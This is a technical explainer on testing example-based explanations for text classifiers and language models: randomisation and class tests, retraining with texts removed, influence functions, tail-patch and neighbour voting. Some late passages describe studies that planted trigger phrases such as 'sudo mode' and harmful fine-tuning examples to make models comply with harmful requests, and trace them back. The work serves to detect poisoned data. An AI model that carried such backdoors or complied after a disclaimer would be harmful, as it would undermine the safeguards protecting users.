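### How far the criticism of randomisation tests applies

Binder, Weber and colleagues argued in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023) that the randomisation test can favour worse explanations. They studied saliency maps for image classifiers, and guided backpropagation did badly on the test. But when they blurred the regions each method marked as important, blurring guided backpropagation's regions lowered the classifier's confidence more than blurring those of several methods that had passed.

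Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should change when the model does, but they would use the randomisation test only to detect whether there is any change, not to rank methods. They give two main reasons. First, pure noise gets an excellent score, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Second, randomising only the upper layers leaves part of the model's behaviour intact. If the lower layers filter out a patch of grass, it can't affect the output whatever the upper layers' weights are, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank both before and after randomisation. Skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, have a similar effect. Randomising one layer of the image network ResNet-34 left its class scores strongly correlated with the original ones.

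The point about noise applies fully to neighbours. Last-layer cosine has a correlation of 0.07 on AGNews and the cosine between gradients has 0.01, but this difference is no reason to prefer the gradients, because a program that shuffled the training reviews at random would get about 0. The point about intact behaviour applies when a developer resets only some layers, because BERT also has skip connections. It applies less to the full reset that Hanawa and colleagues used, although two texts with the same words will still tend to get similar vectors. Binder and colleagues also prove that strongly active channels usually keep dominating after randomisation, but their proof assumes that activations are never negative, which isn't true of BERT.

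*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes one version of the randomisation test that averages out noise and another that avoids biased measures of similarity between maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that an explanation method can pass randomisation checks and still be uninformative, and neither version removes this limit.

### Whether the nearest text has the same label

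Hanawa and colleagues also devised two tests of whether the retrieved examples would seem plausible to a user. In the identical class test, the stored label of the nearest training example must match the label that the model predicted. They reason that a user who is told that an image shows a cat because a similar image showed a dog may stop trusting the model, even when it is right. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) point out in *DualView* that randomly chosen training examples would pass this test 1/*C* of the time with *C* equally common classes, which is half the time for a two-label sentiment classifier.

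The identical subclass test is harder, and it does require training on altered labels. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the original classes into two groups, so that sports and business news might both become "A", and trained a model to predict only the group. For each test example that the model classified correctly, they then checked whether the nearest training example came from the same original class. The table shows the share of test examples that passed each test. The text columns are for the Bi-LSTM.

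| Measure | Average, all datasets: class / subclass | TREC: class / subclass | AGNews: class / subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs compared directly, cosine | 0.669 / 0.621 | 0.73 / 0.82 | 0.47 / 0.49 |
| Last layer, cosine | 0.888 / 0.636 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.85 / 0.54 |
| Last layer, dot product | 0.579 / 0.284 | 0.93 / 0.40 | 0.89 / 0.52 |
| Influence function | 0.372 / 0.309 | 0.29 / 0.31 | 0.24 / 0.25 |
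| Cosine between gradients | 0.996 / 0.753 | 1.00 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.65 |

Comparing the inputs directly, without the model, does about as well as last-layer cosine on the subclass test. Last-layer cosine is clearly better only on the class test, which fits the earlier evidence that training pulls examples with the same label together. Longer lists of neighbours are less uniform. On AGNews, all ten nearest examples by last-layer cosine had the predicted class for 51% of test examples and the right subclass for about 1%.

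### Why measures without normalisation fail

The dot product favours longer vectors, so a few very long ones can rank as the nearest neighbours of many unrelated texts, even texts whose vectors are almost at right angles to them.

Influence functions have the same weakness because they are also dot products between gradients, which are rescaled to account for the shape of the training loss. The gradient for a training example measures how the model's weights would have to change to fit it better, so it tends to be long for examples that the model fits badly, such as mislabelled or unusual ones. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, Hanawa and colleagues found that influence functions almost always selected the few examples with very long gradients, whatever the class of the test image. Dividing out the lengths raised the class score for the Bi-LSTM from 0.24 to 1.00 on AGNews and from 0.29 to 0.99 on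 TREC.

The original influence scores may still be accurate measures of influence. An unusual example may really have affected many predictions, and the class test penalises any method that returns it. The dot product's low average also depends partly on the datasets. It beat cosine on the class test on both text datasets, though it did much worse on the subclass test on TREC.

### Passing by repeating the label

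The cosine between gradients did best on both tests, but its nearly perfect class score is built into the calculation. For the final linear step, ignoring the constants, Hanawa and colleagues show that

cos(gradient, gradient′) = cos(*r*, *r′*) × cos(*h*, *h′*)

where *r* is the list of predicted probabilities minus the correct answer, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. For the test text, the predicted label stands in for the correct one. With two labels, let *p* be the probability of "positive". A text labelled "negative" has *r* = (−*p*, *p*), and a text labelled "positive" has *r* = (1 − *p*, *p* − 1). These always point in opposite directions, so cos(*r*, *r′*) is 1 when the labels match and −1 when they don't.

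In a sentiment classifier's final step, this measure is cosine similarity with the sign flipped for training texts with the other label. If the embeddings point in roughly the same direction, as they often do, texts with the other label can't rank first, and a developer could get the same result by searching only the texts with the predicted label. The full measure also uses gradients from the earlier layers. These contribute something, since Hanawa and colleagues found that the label part alone did no better than chance on the subclass test.

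A useless method can easily pass these tests. For example, a program could look up the predicted label, list the training texts with that label in random order, and put the rest at the bottom. It would score 1.00 on the class test, and resetting the model would reorder most of its list. With four equally common topics merged into two labels, it would score about 0.5 on the subclass test. Last-layer cosine did hardly better on AGNews, scoring 0.54.

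The class test is a particularly poor guide for debugging because a neighbour passes by agreeing with the prediction, even when the prediction is wrong. In the first film-site example, the review "Critics called it a mess. I loved every minute" is mislabelled "negative". If it were the nearest neighbour, it would pass the test with that label and fail once the label was corrected.

*quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) is free software that includes the class test, although its first versions mainly handle image classifiers. Its guide, *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?*, lists the comparison with a randomised model among heuristics, separately from tests that compare the scores with the results of actual retraining.

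### Consistency and sufficiency

The class test compares one text with one neighbour. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, instead look at all the texts that receive the same explanation. Let *f*(*x*) be the classifier's prediction for a text *x*, and let *e*(*x*) be its explanation, here its nearest stored text. They define two measures:

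- **Consistency** is the probability that another text *x′* has the same prediction as *x*, given that *e*(*x′*) = *e*(*x*).
- **Sufficiency** is the probability that *x′* has the same prediction as *x*, given that the explanation *e*(*x*) also applies to *x′*, even if *x′* received a different one.

Averaging either measure over many texts gives a score for the whole method. For neighbours, one has to decide when a stored text "applies" to another text. If it applies only to texts that have it as their nearest neighbour, the two measures are the same. Dasgupta and colleagues also suggest letting it apply to every text within a fixed distance.

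Suppose that 40 new reviews all have "A dull, overlong mess" as their nearest training review, and the classifier labels 34 of them negative and 6 positive. Each review labelled negative shares its label with 33 of the other 39, and each review labelled positive shares its label with 5. The average consistency for this neighbour is (34 × 33 + 6 × 5) / (40 × 39), or about 0.74. If the classifier labels 70% of all reviews negative, two random reviews get the same label 58% of the time by chance.

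The margin guarantee alone can also make sufficiency high. If ‖*w*‖ is again 0.5, the top neighbour of the first misjudged review, which has a gap of −2.5, lies 5 from the boundary. With a distance limit below 5, its sufficiency is exactly 1, whatever the reasons for the label.

You can measure a neighbour's consistency only if it turns up more than once. Dasgupta and colleagues propose an estimator that gives a score of 0 to any explanation that appears only once. In an experiment on film-review sentiment, they explained a word-counting classifier by highlighting words. Highlighting the word with the largest weight scored 0.69 for consistency, and always highlighting the first word scored 0.37. Highlighting the entire review scored 0 because no two reviews were the same, although its true consistency is 1. They also prove that if every explanation is different, no finite sample can distinguish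 a perfectly consistent method from one with a consistency of 0.5.

A search through 25,000 training reviews comes close to this situation, since most neighbours of 1,000 test reviews will appear only once or twice. The developer can get a usable estimate by searching a few hundred representative reviews instead, but the estimate then applies only to that smaller collection and to similar test texts. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided a census dataset into two populations with different mixes of labels, the consistency of all four methods they tested differed between the populations, and a different method was the most consistent in each.

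### Other training seeds and other wordings

If a developer fine-tunes the classifier again on the same reviews with a different random seed, the new version may have similar accuracy but different neighbours. The usual way to compare the two versions' neighbours is neighbourhood overlap, which *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) defines as the fraction of the *k* nearest neighbours that two sets of vectors share, averaged over the texts. If each version lists ten neighbours for a review and four reviews appear in both lists, the overlap for that review is 0.4. *To Align or Not To Align* (2026) uses the same measure to compare different encoders, and the comparison works even when their vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

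Other ways of comparing representations can mislead. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) compared image classifiers that differed only in their initial weights, and found that cosine similarity between their representations did not predict how many neighbours they shared. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) compared two BERT models pretrained with different seeds. By one standard measure, the two models' seventh layers differed more from each other than the seventh layer differed from any other layer of the same model. By another measure, they differed less than the seventh layer did from the fourth or tenth.

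Nielsen and colleagues trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings, changing only the random seed. Cats were next to dogs and cars next to trucks in all ten, but aeroplanes were next to birds in only five. Some neighbour relations evidently come from the data and others from chance in training. These were relations between whole classes, though, and the neighbours of individual texts may vary more.

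The overlap between seeds is easier to interpret when compared with the overlap with a random model. Suppose two trained versions share four of ten neighbours on average, but each also shares three of ten with a version that has random weights. Most of the overlap between the trained versions could then come from the texts themselves. A low overlap between seeds weakens any explanation that attributes the error to the training data, though it doesn't make the list wrong for the classifier that the film site runs. If five versions all misclassify the Marrick review but only one retrieves reviews that name her, her name is unlikely to be the cause.

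Rewording the review takes less compute because it needs no retraining. The developer writes several versions that express the same opinion, and records how much each version's neighbour list overlaps with the original list and how much the gap between the logits changes. If the list changes but the gap doesn't, the neighbours depended on something that hardly affects the label, like the director's name in case A.

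The opposite result, in which the label flips but the list stays the same, is more serious because the list doesn't reflect whatever decided the label. This can hardly happen with Euclidean neighbours from the penultimate layer. In case A, rewording the negation moved the gap by 3.4. Since ‖*w*‖ is 0.5, the vector moved by at least 6.8, so a neighbour that was 2 away is now at least 4.8 away. It can easily happen with a separate encoder, which may give "did not want it to end" and "wanted it to go on" almost the same vector while the classifier gives them opposite labels.

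## Checking whether the neighbours shaped the prediction through training

A neighbour list can pass all of these checks even if the classifier learned its mistake from other texts. To find out whether the neighbours contributed, the developer has to change the training data and retrain the classifier, or estimate the effect of doing so.

### Removing texts and retraining

The developer learns little from removing the neighbours and retraining without comparison runs, because retraining on the full training set also changes the gap between the logits. The table gives invented results for the Marrick review in case B, where the director's name caused the error. Of the film site's 25,000 training reviews, 375 negative and 125 positive reviews name her.

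| Removed before retraining | Average gap over five seeds | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.9 | −2.4 to −1.4 |
| The ten nearest neighbours | −1.7 | −2.3 to −1.2 |
| Ten random negative reviews | −1.9 | −2.4 to −1.5 |
| All 375 negative reviews that name Marrick | +0.8 | +0.3 to +1.4 |
| 375 random negative reviews | −1.8 | −2.3 to −1.3 |

Removing the ten neighbours changed the average gap by only 0.2, but they may still have contributed to the error. Six of them belong to the group that led the classifier to treat the name as negative, and the other 369 members of that group were still in the training data. Removing the whole group changed the label to positive. That result somewhat exaggerates the harm the group did, because the 125 positive reviews stayed in and made the name a sign of praise.

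The random reviews need the same label as the neighbours they are compared with. Penultimate-layer neighbours mostly share the predicted label, so removing them leaves the classifier with fewer examples of that label, as would removing any other reviews with that label. It also helps to record the gaps of some unrelated reviews classified as negative. If those gaps change just as much, the removal has weakened negative predictions in general.

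Several seeds are necessary because of the noise. If the gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 0.25, so a change of 0.2 could easily be chance. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) reduced this noise by pairing their runs. For each of 50 seeds, they trained the text generator GPT-2 small once on 1,024 passages and then 50 more times, each time with one passage missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed started from the same weights and used the same batches in the same order, apart from the missing passage.

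The reverse experiment is to train only on the retrieved texts. *IAEval* (Gu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proposes measures of four requirements for attribution methods: sufficiency, completeness, stability and plausibility. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) cites it as an example of checking whether training on the selected texts alone reproduces the full model's output. Sentiment neighbours would pass this test too easily, because a classifier trained on ten reviews that are all labelled "negative" will call everything negative.

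Producing the table above would take 25 training runs for one review. That is feasible with a BERT classifier but not with a large language model. Removing single examples and retraining takes too much compute at that scale, according to *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a set of benchmark tasks for attribution methods. Even the usual approximation, which trains on random subsets, takes hundreds of runs.

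### Estimating the effect from gradients

An influence function uses the finished classifier to estimate the effect of removing a training text, without retraining. It relies on the gradient of each text, which lists how fast the loss on that text would rise as each weight increased. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the text's label. At the end of training, the gradients of all the training texts should roughly cancel out, because otherwise a small change to the weights would still reduce the total loss. Removing one text upsets this balance, so retraining would change the weights slightly. The size of that change depends on the Hessian *H*, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction.

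Let *g* be the gradient of the text in question, calculated for its predicted label, and *g_i* the gradient of training text *i*. Removing that text from a set of *n* changes the loss on the text in question by approximately

*g* · *H*⁻¹*g_i* / *n*

Suppose the model has only one weight, and *n* = 1,000, *g_i* = 4, *g* = 3 and *H* = 2. Removing the training text shifts the weight by 4 / (2 × 1,000) = 0.002. This raises the loss by 3 × 0.002 = 0.006, so a probability of 0.91 falls to about 0.905. A positive score therefore means that the training text supported the prediction.

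Pezeshkpour and colleagues estimate that storing the full Hessian for BERT would take about 12 petabytes, so researchers approximate it, restrict the calculation to a few layers, or leave *H* out. Without *H*, the score is the dot product of the two gradients, or their cosine similarity if it ignores their lengths. A related method, TracIn, adds up these dot products over several saved versions of the model to estimate how much the loss on one text changed each time the model took a training step on another (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022, *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*).

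Gradient scores and neighbour searches can rank the same texts very differently. For two texts with the same label, the dot product of their gradients in the final linear step, ignoring the constants, is

2 *e e′* (*h* · *h′*)

where *e* and *e′* are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the wrong label for each text. In the first film-site example, the classifier gives the top neighbour's stored label a probability of 0.92, so *e′* is 0.08. For the mislabelled review in fifth place, *e′* is 0.25. If the vectors have similar lengths, the mislabelled review gets about three times the top neighbour's score, because the classifier fits it less well. A neighbour search takes no account of that.

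Gradient scores also have weaknesses. Han and colleagues explain that influence functions are guaranteed to be accurate only if the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and training has reached that point. BERT's loss isn't convex, and developers often stop training early. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that the matrix can be inverted. Estimates from the finished model can also miss texts that mattered earlier in training, because a text has almost no gradient once the classifier fits it almost perfectly.

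Han and colleagues tested the estimates on BERT by retraining it with five seeds. For each SST-2 test sentence, they removed the 10% of training examples with the most positive influence scores. Confidence in the prediction fell by 6.0% on average, compared with 1.7% when they removed a random 10%. In natural language inference it fell by 11.6%, while random removal raised it by 0.1%. The scores therefore identified groups of texts that affected the predictions, but predicting the effect of a single text is harder. Across 2,550 training runs, Li and colleagues found that the scores of two gradient methods had average rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.36 with the measured effects.

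In *Compact Example-Based Explanations*, Schoenegger and Roth summarise several studies in which influence functions poorly predicted the results of retraining deep models that had not finished converging. One explanation is that retraining lets a model drift from its original predictions. Influence functions agree better with a measure that penalises this drift. A developer debugging one set of weights might prefer that measure, but it doesn't show what the classifier would have learned without a given training text.

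### Removing neighbours from BERT's training data

Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran the removal test on BERT sentiment classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT on the 6,920 training sentences of SST-2 and chose 50 random test sentences. For each test sentence, they ranked the training sentences by several methods, removed the top 50 or 500, retrained, and measured the change in the probability of the label BERT originally predicted. They did the same for MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, with 10,000 training pairs.

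| Texts removed | SST-2: 50 / 500 removed | MNLI: 50 / 500 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 / −0.021 | −0.039 / −0.029 |
| Nearest by Euclidean distance | −0.028 / −0.540 | −0.102 / −0.266 |
| Nearest by cosine similarity | −0.072 / −0.430 | −0.088 / −0.306 |
| Highest dot product | −0.059 / −0.513 | −0.106 / −0.273 |
| Influence function | −0.054 / −0.526 | −0.042 / −0.407 |
| Influence function, lengths divided out | −0.071 / −0.537 | −0.068 / −0.347 |
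| Dot product of gradients | −0.058 / −0.516 | −0.022 / −0.446 |
| Cosine between gradients | −0.082 / −0.528 | −0.030 / −0.279 |
| Representer points | −0.114 / −0.490 | −0.002 / −0.230 |

Representer points split the classifier's score into one contribution from each training text. All the similarity measures used BERT's penultimate layer.

On SST-2, removing the 50 nearest sentences by Euclidean distance had the same effect as removing 50 random ones, and 50 is far more than a developer would read. Cosine similarity did somewhat better, but the random removals had a standard deviation of about 0.02, so differences of a few hundredths between methods mean little. Removing 500 sentences, about 7% of the training data, roughly halved the probability for every method except random choice. A large neighbourhood evidently contains much of the support for a prediction, but this doesn't show that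 the five nearest sentences contributed more than the hundreds ranked below them.

Removing sentences at random also lowered the probability slightly, and removing 500 lowered it no more than removing 50. The likely cause is retraining itself, because the probability measured is that of the label the first classifier predicted, and a retrained classifier will sometimes predict the other one.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues describe their control as an average over 50 random runs and don't mention matching the labels. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of removing neighbours from the effect of removing 500 sentences with the predicted label. A rough calculation suggests that the change in label balance is too small to explain the result. SST-2 has about 3,460 training sentences per label. Removing 500 with the same label would leave 2,960, and adjusting to the new balance would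 shift the gap between the two labels' logits by log(3,460 / 2,960), or about 0.16, which changes a probability by at most 0.04. A neural network may not adjust by exactly this amount, so confirming the estimate would require a run with matched labels.

A change that affects many texts at once is harder to rule out, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues report only the effect on the test sentence. In another experiment, they used each SST-2 training sentence as the target and checked whether each method ranked that same sentence first. Euclidean distance always did, but the influence function did only 0.01% of the time, because the same few sentences with very long gradients ranked highest for any target. Removing hundreds of badly fitted positive sentences might well make the classifier less likely to label any text positive. If so, the influence function's −0.526 could partly reflect that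 general shift.

It is not very surprising that neighbours and influence functions gave similar results in the removal experiment, because both used the same vectors *h*. The influence functions covered only the final linear step, and combined these vectors with the classifier's errors. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that scores from the top five layers ranked training texts much as scores from the final step did. Leaving out the Hessian also made little difference to the ranking. But the similarity and gradient rankings were only modestly correlated, which suggests that removing quite different sets of 500 sentences can do similar damage.

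On MNLI, removing 50 neighbouring pairs had more effect than removing 50 pairs selected by gradient-based methods. When the researchers removed 500 pairs, the neighbours mostly had less effect. No method was consistently best.

The drop of about 0.53 for influence functions on SST-2 is also far larger than the 6.0% that Han and colleagues found after removing 10% of their data. They trained on 10,000 examples, more than the dataset's 6,920 full training sentences, so their data probably included phrases cut from longer sentences. If so, near-copies of the removed examples would have stayed in the training data. They also froze eight of BERT's twelve layers. Either difference could affect the size of the drop, so a developer can't predict the drop for another classifier from these results.

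The neighbours did well in Pezeshkpour and colleagues' two other tests. In the randomisation test, the similarity rankings had a correlation of at most 0.056 on either dataset, while the influence function's rankings were further from zero on SST-2, at −0.296. The other test used cases where BERT wrongly judged that one sentence followed from another, apparently because the two shared many words. The average overlap between the two sentences was 0.56 in the nearest training pairs, 0.43 in the pairs ranked highest by the influence function and 0.40 in random pairs. Neighbours from a separate sentence encoder did no better than random pairs. The classifier's own neighbours therefore reflected the spurious cue, though this is weaker evidence about training than a removal test would give.

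### One extra training step

The tail-patch test avoids retraining the model from scratch. It trains the finished model for one more step on the retrieved texts and measures how much the probability of the original output rises. In the *LoRIF* paper, Li and colleagues applied it to OLMo-3-7B, an open text generator, using the eight top-ranked training examples for each of 1,000 outputs. They also asked another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate the relevance of the top example from 1 to 5. The table compares LoRIF, the method they introduce, with LoGRA, a gradient method, and with cosine similarity between the model's hidden states.

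| Method | Relevance | Tail-patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden states | 2.83 | 0.144 |
| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.546 |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986 |

The examples with similar hidden states looked more relevant than LoGRA's but had about a quarter of the effect. A developer reading the two lists would probably trust the less influential one. LoRIF's examples looked the most relevant and also had the largest effect, so examples that look relevant can also be influential.

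However, tail-patch favours gradient methods. For a small enough step, the change in the output's log-probability is approximately the step size times the dot product of the gradients for the training text and the output, which is nearly what these methods calculate. Li and colleagues suspect that this is why hidden-state similarity departs most from the general trend in their comparison of tail-patch with retraining. The test also measures the effect of training on a text again, so a text from which the model has already learned all it can may score close to zero.

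A harder test of the same methods used retraining. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 small models on each of 100 random halves of the training data. They added up each method's scores for the passages in each half and checked whether the totals predicted how well the models would do on a given passage. The rank correlation was 0.010 for hidden-state similarity, up to 0.312 for LoGRA and up to 0.343 for LoRIF. This measure doesn't depend on a gradient step, so it is better evidence than tail-patch against hidden-state similarity.

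The very nearest passages could still matter, because the totals include every passage in a half and the irrelevant ones could hide their effect. The researchers also used the vector of each passage's last token, which GPT-2 uses to predict the next token. That vector may summarise a 512-token passage poorly. A sentiment classifier computes the label from the vector *h* alone, so the neighbours of *h* might do better.

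In one case from OLMo-3-7B, a neighbour search missed a training example that both gradient methods ranked first for many different sensitive questions. In that example, an assistant responded to a harmful request with a disclaimer and then complied. Hidden-state similarity instead found examples on the same topics as the questions, and these had much less effect in the tail-patch test. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general habit of complying after a disclaimer. But an example that ranks first for many unrelated questions might just have an unusual gradient, so a removal test would be worth running.

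### Which texts each method puts first

In their November 2026 comparison of 12 attribution methods, Schoenegger and Roth found negligible rank correlation between gradient methods and separate encoders. The correlations were considerably lower than those Pezeshkpour and colleagues had reported for BERT, but the general pattern was the same and varied little across the seven language models. A common shortcut is to retrieve a few hundred neighbours and calculate influence only for those. Schoenegger and Roth therefore advise against filtering with a method from a different family than the one used to calculate influence, because the filter may remove the most influential texts.

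The caution that classification may differ from text generation is reasonable. Gradients are closely tied to embeddings in the final step of a two-label classifier. A long generated answer has a prediction error at every token, so its gradient can differ from its final hidden state in many more ways.

In *Compact Example-Based Explanations* (January 2026), Schoenegger and Roth examined how to choose a few texts from an influence ranking. They measured how well a weighted average of the selected texts' gradients reproduced the output's gradient. Higher scores are better, and a score of 0 decibels is equivalent to predicting a gradient of zero. They used three small text generators with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters.

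| Ten texts chosen by | Score (decibels) |
|---|---|
| Highest influence, two gradient methods | −22.9 and −22.3 |
| Random choice | −2.6 |
| Lowest influence, two gradient methods | −0.1 |
| Most word overlap | 22.2 |

Explaining a prediction with the texts ranked most influential, which is the obvious approach, therefore did much worse than choosing texts at random. A score of −22.9 means that the error was about 14 times as long as the gradient it was meant to reproduce. The scoring method probably contributes to this. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so they can't scale down a selection of texts with very long gradients to match the target. Texts with almost no gradient score close to 0 because their weighted average is also almost zero. This is a simpler explanation for the success of the least influential texts than any special relevance.

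Schoenegger and Roth also trained each model for one step on the selected texts and, separately, on a random selection of the same size. The random selection is a useful control for any tail-patch test. Over all selections, their score correlated at only 0.09 with how much more the selected texts supported the output than the random ones did. Among selections that scored above 0 decibels, the correlation was 0.58. A low score therefore shows little about the effect of training, while a high one is more informative. They didn't test hidden-state neighbours, but the success of word overlap suggests that similar texts can have similar gradients even when influence rankings put other texts first.

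### Evidence in favour of similar texts

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, compared hidden-state similarity with three gradient methods on fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models with seven billion parameters. Their results favoured similarity. One task, close to sentiment classification, was to name the emotion in a sentence. The training text ranked first by similarity had the same emotion as the test sentence 88.5% of the time for Llama-2 and 92.2% for Mistral, compared with 27% to 44% for the gradient methods.

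This result depends on the assumption that texts of the same class are the influential ones. The test is much the same as the identical class test of Hanawa and colleagues, which a program could pass by picking any text with the predicted label. To check whether the selected texts mattered, Li and colleagues fine-tuned new models on them alone. The models trained on the similarity method's choices were more accurate on the emotion task. That makes similarity a good way to choose training data, but a text can be useful to a new model without having caused the old model's prediction.

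Their experiment with harmful data has a firmer basis. After fine-tuning on harmless examples, Llama-2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests. Adding 20 harmful examples to 230 harmless ones raised this to 90.48%, so the 20 examples as a group caused the change. When the researchers traced harmful answers back to the training data, the nearest example was one of the 20 in 97.7% of cases, compared with 7.3% for the best gradient method. For Mistral the figures were 96.0% and 21.2%, although only 16.1% of the harmful examples appeared among the 20 nearest. The first neighbour was therefore much more reliable than the rest of the list.

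Similarity also did well when the researchers planted trigger phrases such as "sudo mode" in the training data and looked for examples with the same trigger. A plain word search might have found these examples too, but they didn't include one in the comparison.

They give three reasons why influence functions fail. First, damping can make the inverse Hessian almost a multiple of the identity matrix, so that it contributes nothing. Second, gradients are unstable when training hasn't clearly converged. Third, the size of the change in the weights doesn't show how behaviour changed, since harmless and harmful fine-tuning moved Llama-2's weights equally far. The third reason is weaker than it looks, because an influence function multiplies the change in the weights by the test text's gradient, which accounts for the direction of the change. The first reason doesn't apply to every model. In the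 GPT-2 experiments in *LoRIF*, the plain dot product of gradients had a correlation of only 0.058 with retraining, compared with 0.312 for LoGRA, which uses the Hessian.

Jiao and colleagues found that no method was best on every task in DATE-LM. They class hidden-state similarity as a baseline rather than an attribution method, but simple baselines sometimes matched or beat the attribution methods. One task was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. It became much harder when the harmless examples included refusals of unsafe requests, which resemble the unsafe examples in style. Positive reviews that quote insults would make a similar test for a sentiment classifier.

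Akyürek and colleagues taught a language model facts it hadn't known, so they could tell which examples had taught it each fact. To make those examples harder to find, they mixed them with the examples that shared the most words with the question, random examples, and random examples with the same answer. The last group serves the same purpose as random reviews with the same label. On real facts, word overlap found the teaching examples better than either gradients or embeddings. On invented facts with varied wording, the best gradient and embedding results were much better than those from word overlap.

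A developer could borrow this idea by inserting an invented name into 200 negative training reviews and fine-tuning a copy of the classifier. If adding the name to a positive review then makes the copy classify it as negative, the developer knows the altered reviews caused the error. The developer can count how many of the 200 altered reviews appear among the neighbours of a misclassified review that contains the name, and check whether other negative reviews take their place.

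### The smallest set that changes the label

A developer can also look for the smallest set of training texts whose removal would flip the prediction, rather than starting from the neighbours. In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) use influence functions to estimate how much removing each text would change the predicted probability. They sort the texts by that estimate and add them to the set until their total estimated effect is enough to flip the prediction. They then update the weights as if those texts were gone, recalculate the estimates, and look for a smaller set within the first.

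They tested this on logistic regression, a linear classifier, using either word counts or fixed BERT embeddings as input. The loss is strictly convex, so retraining on the same data gives the same weights whatever the random seed. For film reviews with BERT embeddings, the method found a candidate set of training reviews to remove for 79% of test reviews. Removing the set and retraining flipped the prediction for 72% of all test reviews. The sets contained 303 reviews on average, or 151 with word counts. They may not be the smallest possible sets, but their size suggests why removing five neighbours so rarely changes a predicted label.

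Some sets were tiny. One model labelled a positive review "negative", although it read "Manages to transcend the sex drugs and show tunes plot into something far richer". Removing a single negative training review, which read "An overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", flipped the label. Yang and colleagues consider the resemblance between the two reviews superficial, which might be a reason to dispute the prediction. A word-based neighbour search could well have found the training review too, but only retraining without it shows that the label depended on it.

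The size of the set also gives information that the probability doesn't. Flipping a confident prediction tended to require removing more texts, but some confident predictions depended on only a few. Several different sets may flip the same prediction, so a text in one set isn't necessarily the only cause, and a text outside it may still have influenced the prediction. Su and colleagues also search for such sets with wrapper boxes, in which the neighbours can decide the label.

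If the developer suspects wrong labels, correcting them is a more natural test than removing the texts. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) adapts the method to find a small set of texts whose relabelling would flip a prediction. These sets were smaller than those found by other ways of altering the training data, probably because changing a label removes support for one answer and adds support for the other.

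The linear setting also suggests a quick test for a BERT classifier. The developer can freeze the encoder, store every training review's vector *h*, and refit only the final step, with a small penalty on large weights so that there is a single best solution. They can then remove or relabel the neighbours, refit, and compare the gaps. Each fit takes seconds and involves no random variation, so it is easy to test groups of 5, 50 and 500 neighbours against random groups with the same label. A large change shows that the final step depended on those reviews. If nothing changes, the neighbours may still have affected the label by shaping the encoder, which only retraining the whole classifier would reveal.

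## Making the neighbours decide the label

The film site's classifier can label a review without using any stored text, so the developer needs removal tests to find out whether the neighbours mattered. Alternatively, the developer could keep the encoder and replace the final linear step with a majority vote among the neighbours, which gives a review the label most of them have. The listed texts would then determine the label, but it would come from a different classifier.

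### Voting in every layer

The method in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* takes votes from all of a network's layers. Wallace and colleagues adapted it from images to text, as follows:

1. After training, run every training text through the network. Store the vector from each layer, along with the label that the network predicts for the text.
2. Run the new text through the network and take its vector from each layer.
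3. In each layer, find the 75 stored vectors closest to it.
4. Count the labels of all these neighbours and give the new text the most common one.
5. Record the share of neighbours with that label, called the conformity.

Their LSTM classifier has five such layers, so 375 votes decide each prediction, and the same training text can supply more than one of them. If 330 of the votes are positive, the label is "positive" and the conformity is 330/375, or 0.88.

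Replacing the final step with this vote hardly changed accuracy. On sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), an LSTM scored 86.7% with its usual final step and 86.6% with the vote. A convolutional network scored 85.7% with its usual final step and 85.8% with the vote. The largest difference on any other task was 0.4 percentage points.

The original method also uses the neighbours to detect inputs unlike the training data, for which a network can still output a high probability. It counts the neighbours whose labels differ from the prediction and compares that count with the counts for labelled examples held back from training. The prediction's credibility is the share of held-back examples whose count is at least as high. For distorted images and images of classes absent from the training data, credibility was below 10%, while the network's confidence was between 20% and 50%.

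### Scoring words by lost votes

Wallace and colleagues also used conformity to measure each word's importance. They removed the word, repeated the search, and recorded how much conformity dropped. This highlighted an average of 3.65 words per SST sentence of about 20 words, compared with 5.79 when they measured the drop in the usual classifier's confidence.

To see whether the scores reflected context, they took positive sentences containing "great", replaced it with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front of the new word. This gave 66 sentences. They then ranked the words in each sentence from most negative to most positive, so rank 1 is the word that counted most strongly against the positive label. The average rank of "terribly" was 7.9 with conformity, 1.68 with confidence and 1.1 with a gradient-based score.

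Wallace and colleagues conclude that conformity gives better explanations, since "terribly impressive" is praise. Its explanations are certainly more plausible, but the confidence score directly measures the original classifier. Removing "terribly" raised that classifier's confidence in "positive" more than removing almost any other word did. A developer debugging the classifier needs to know that it treats "terribly" as a bad sign, and the conformity score would hide this.

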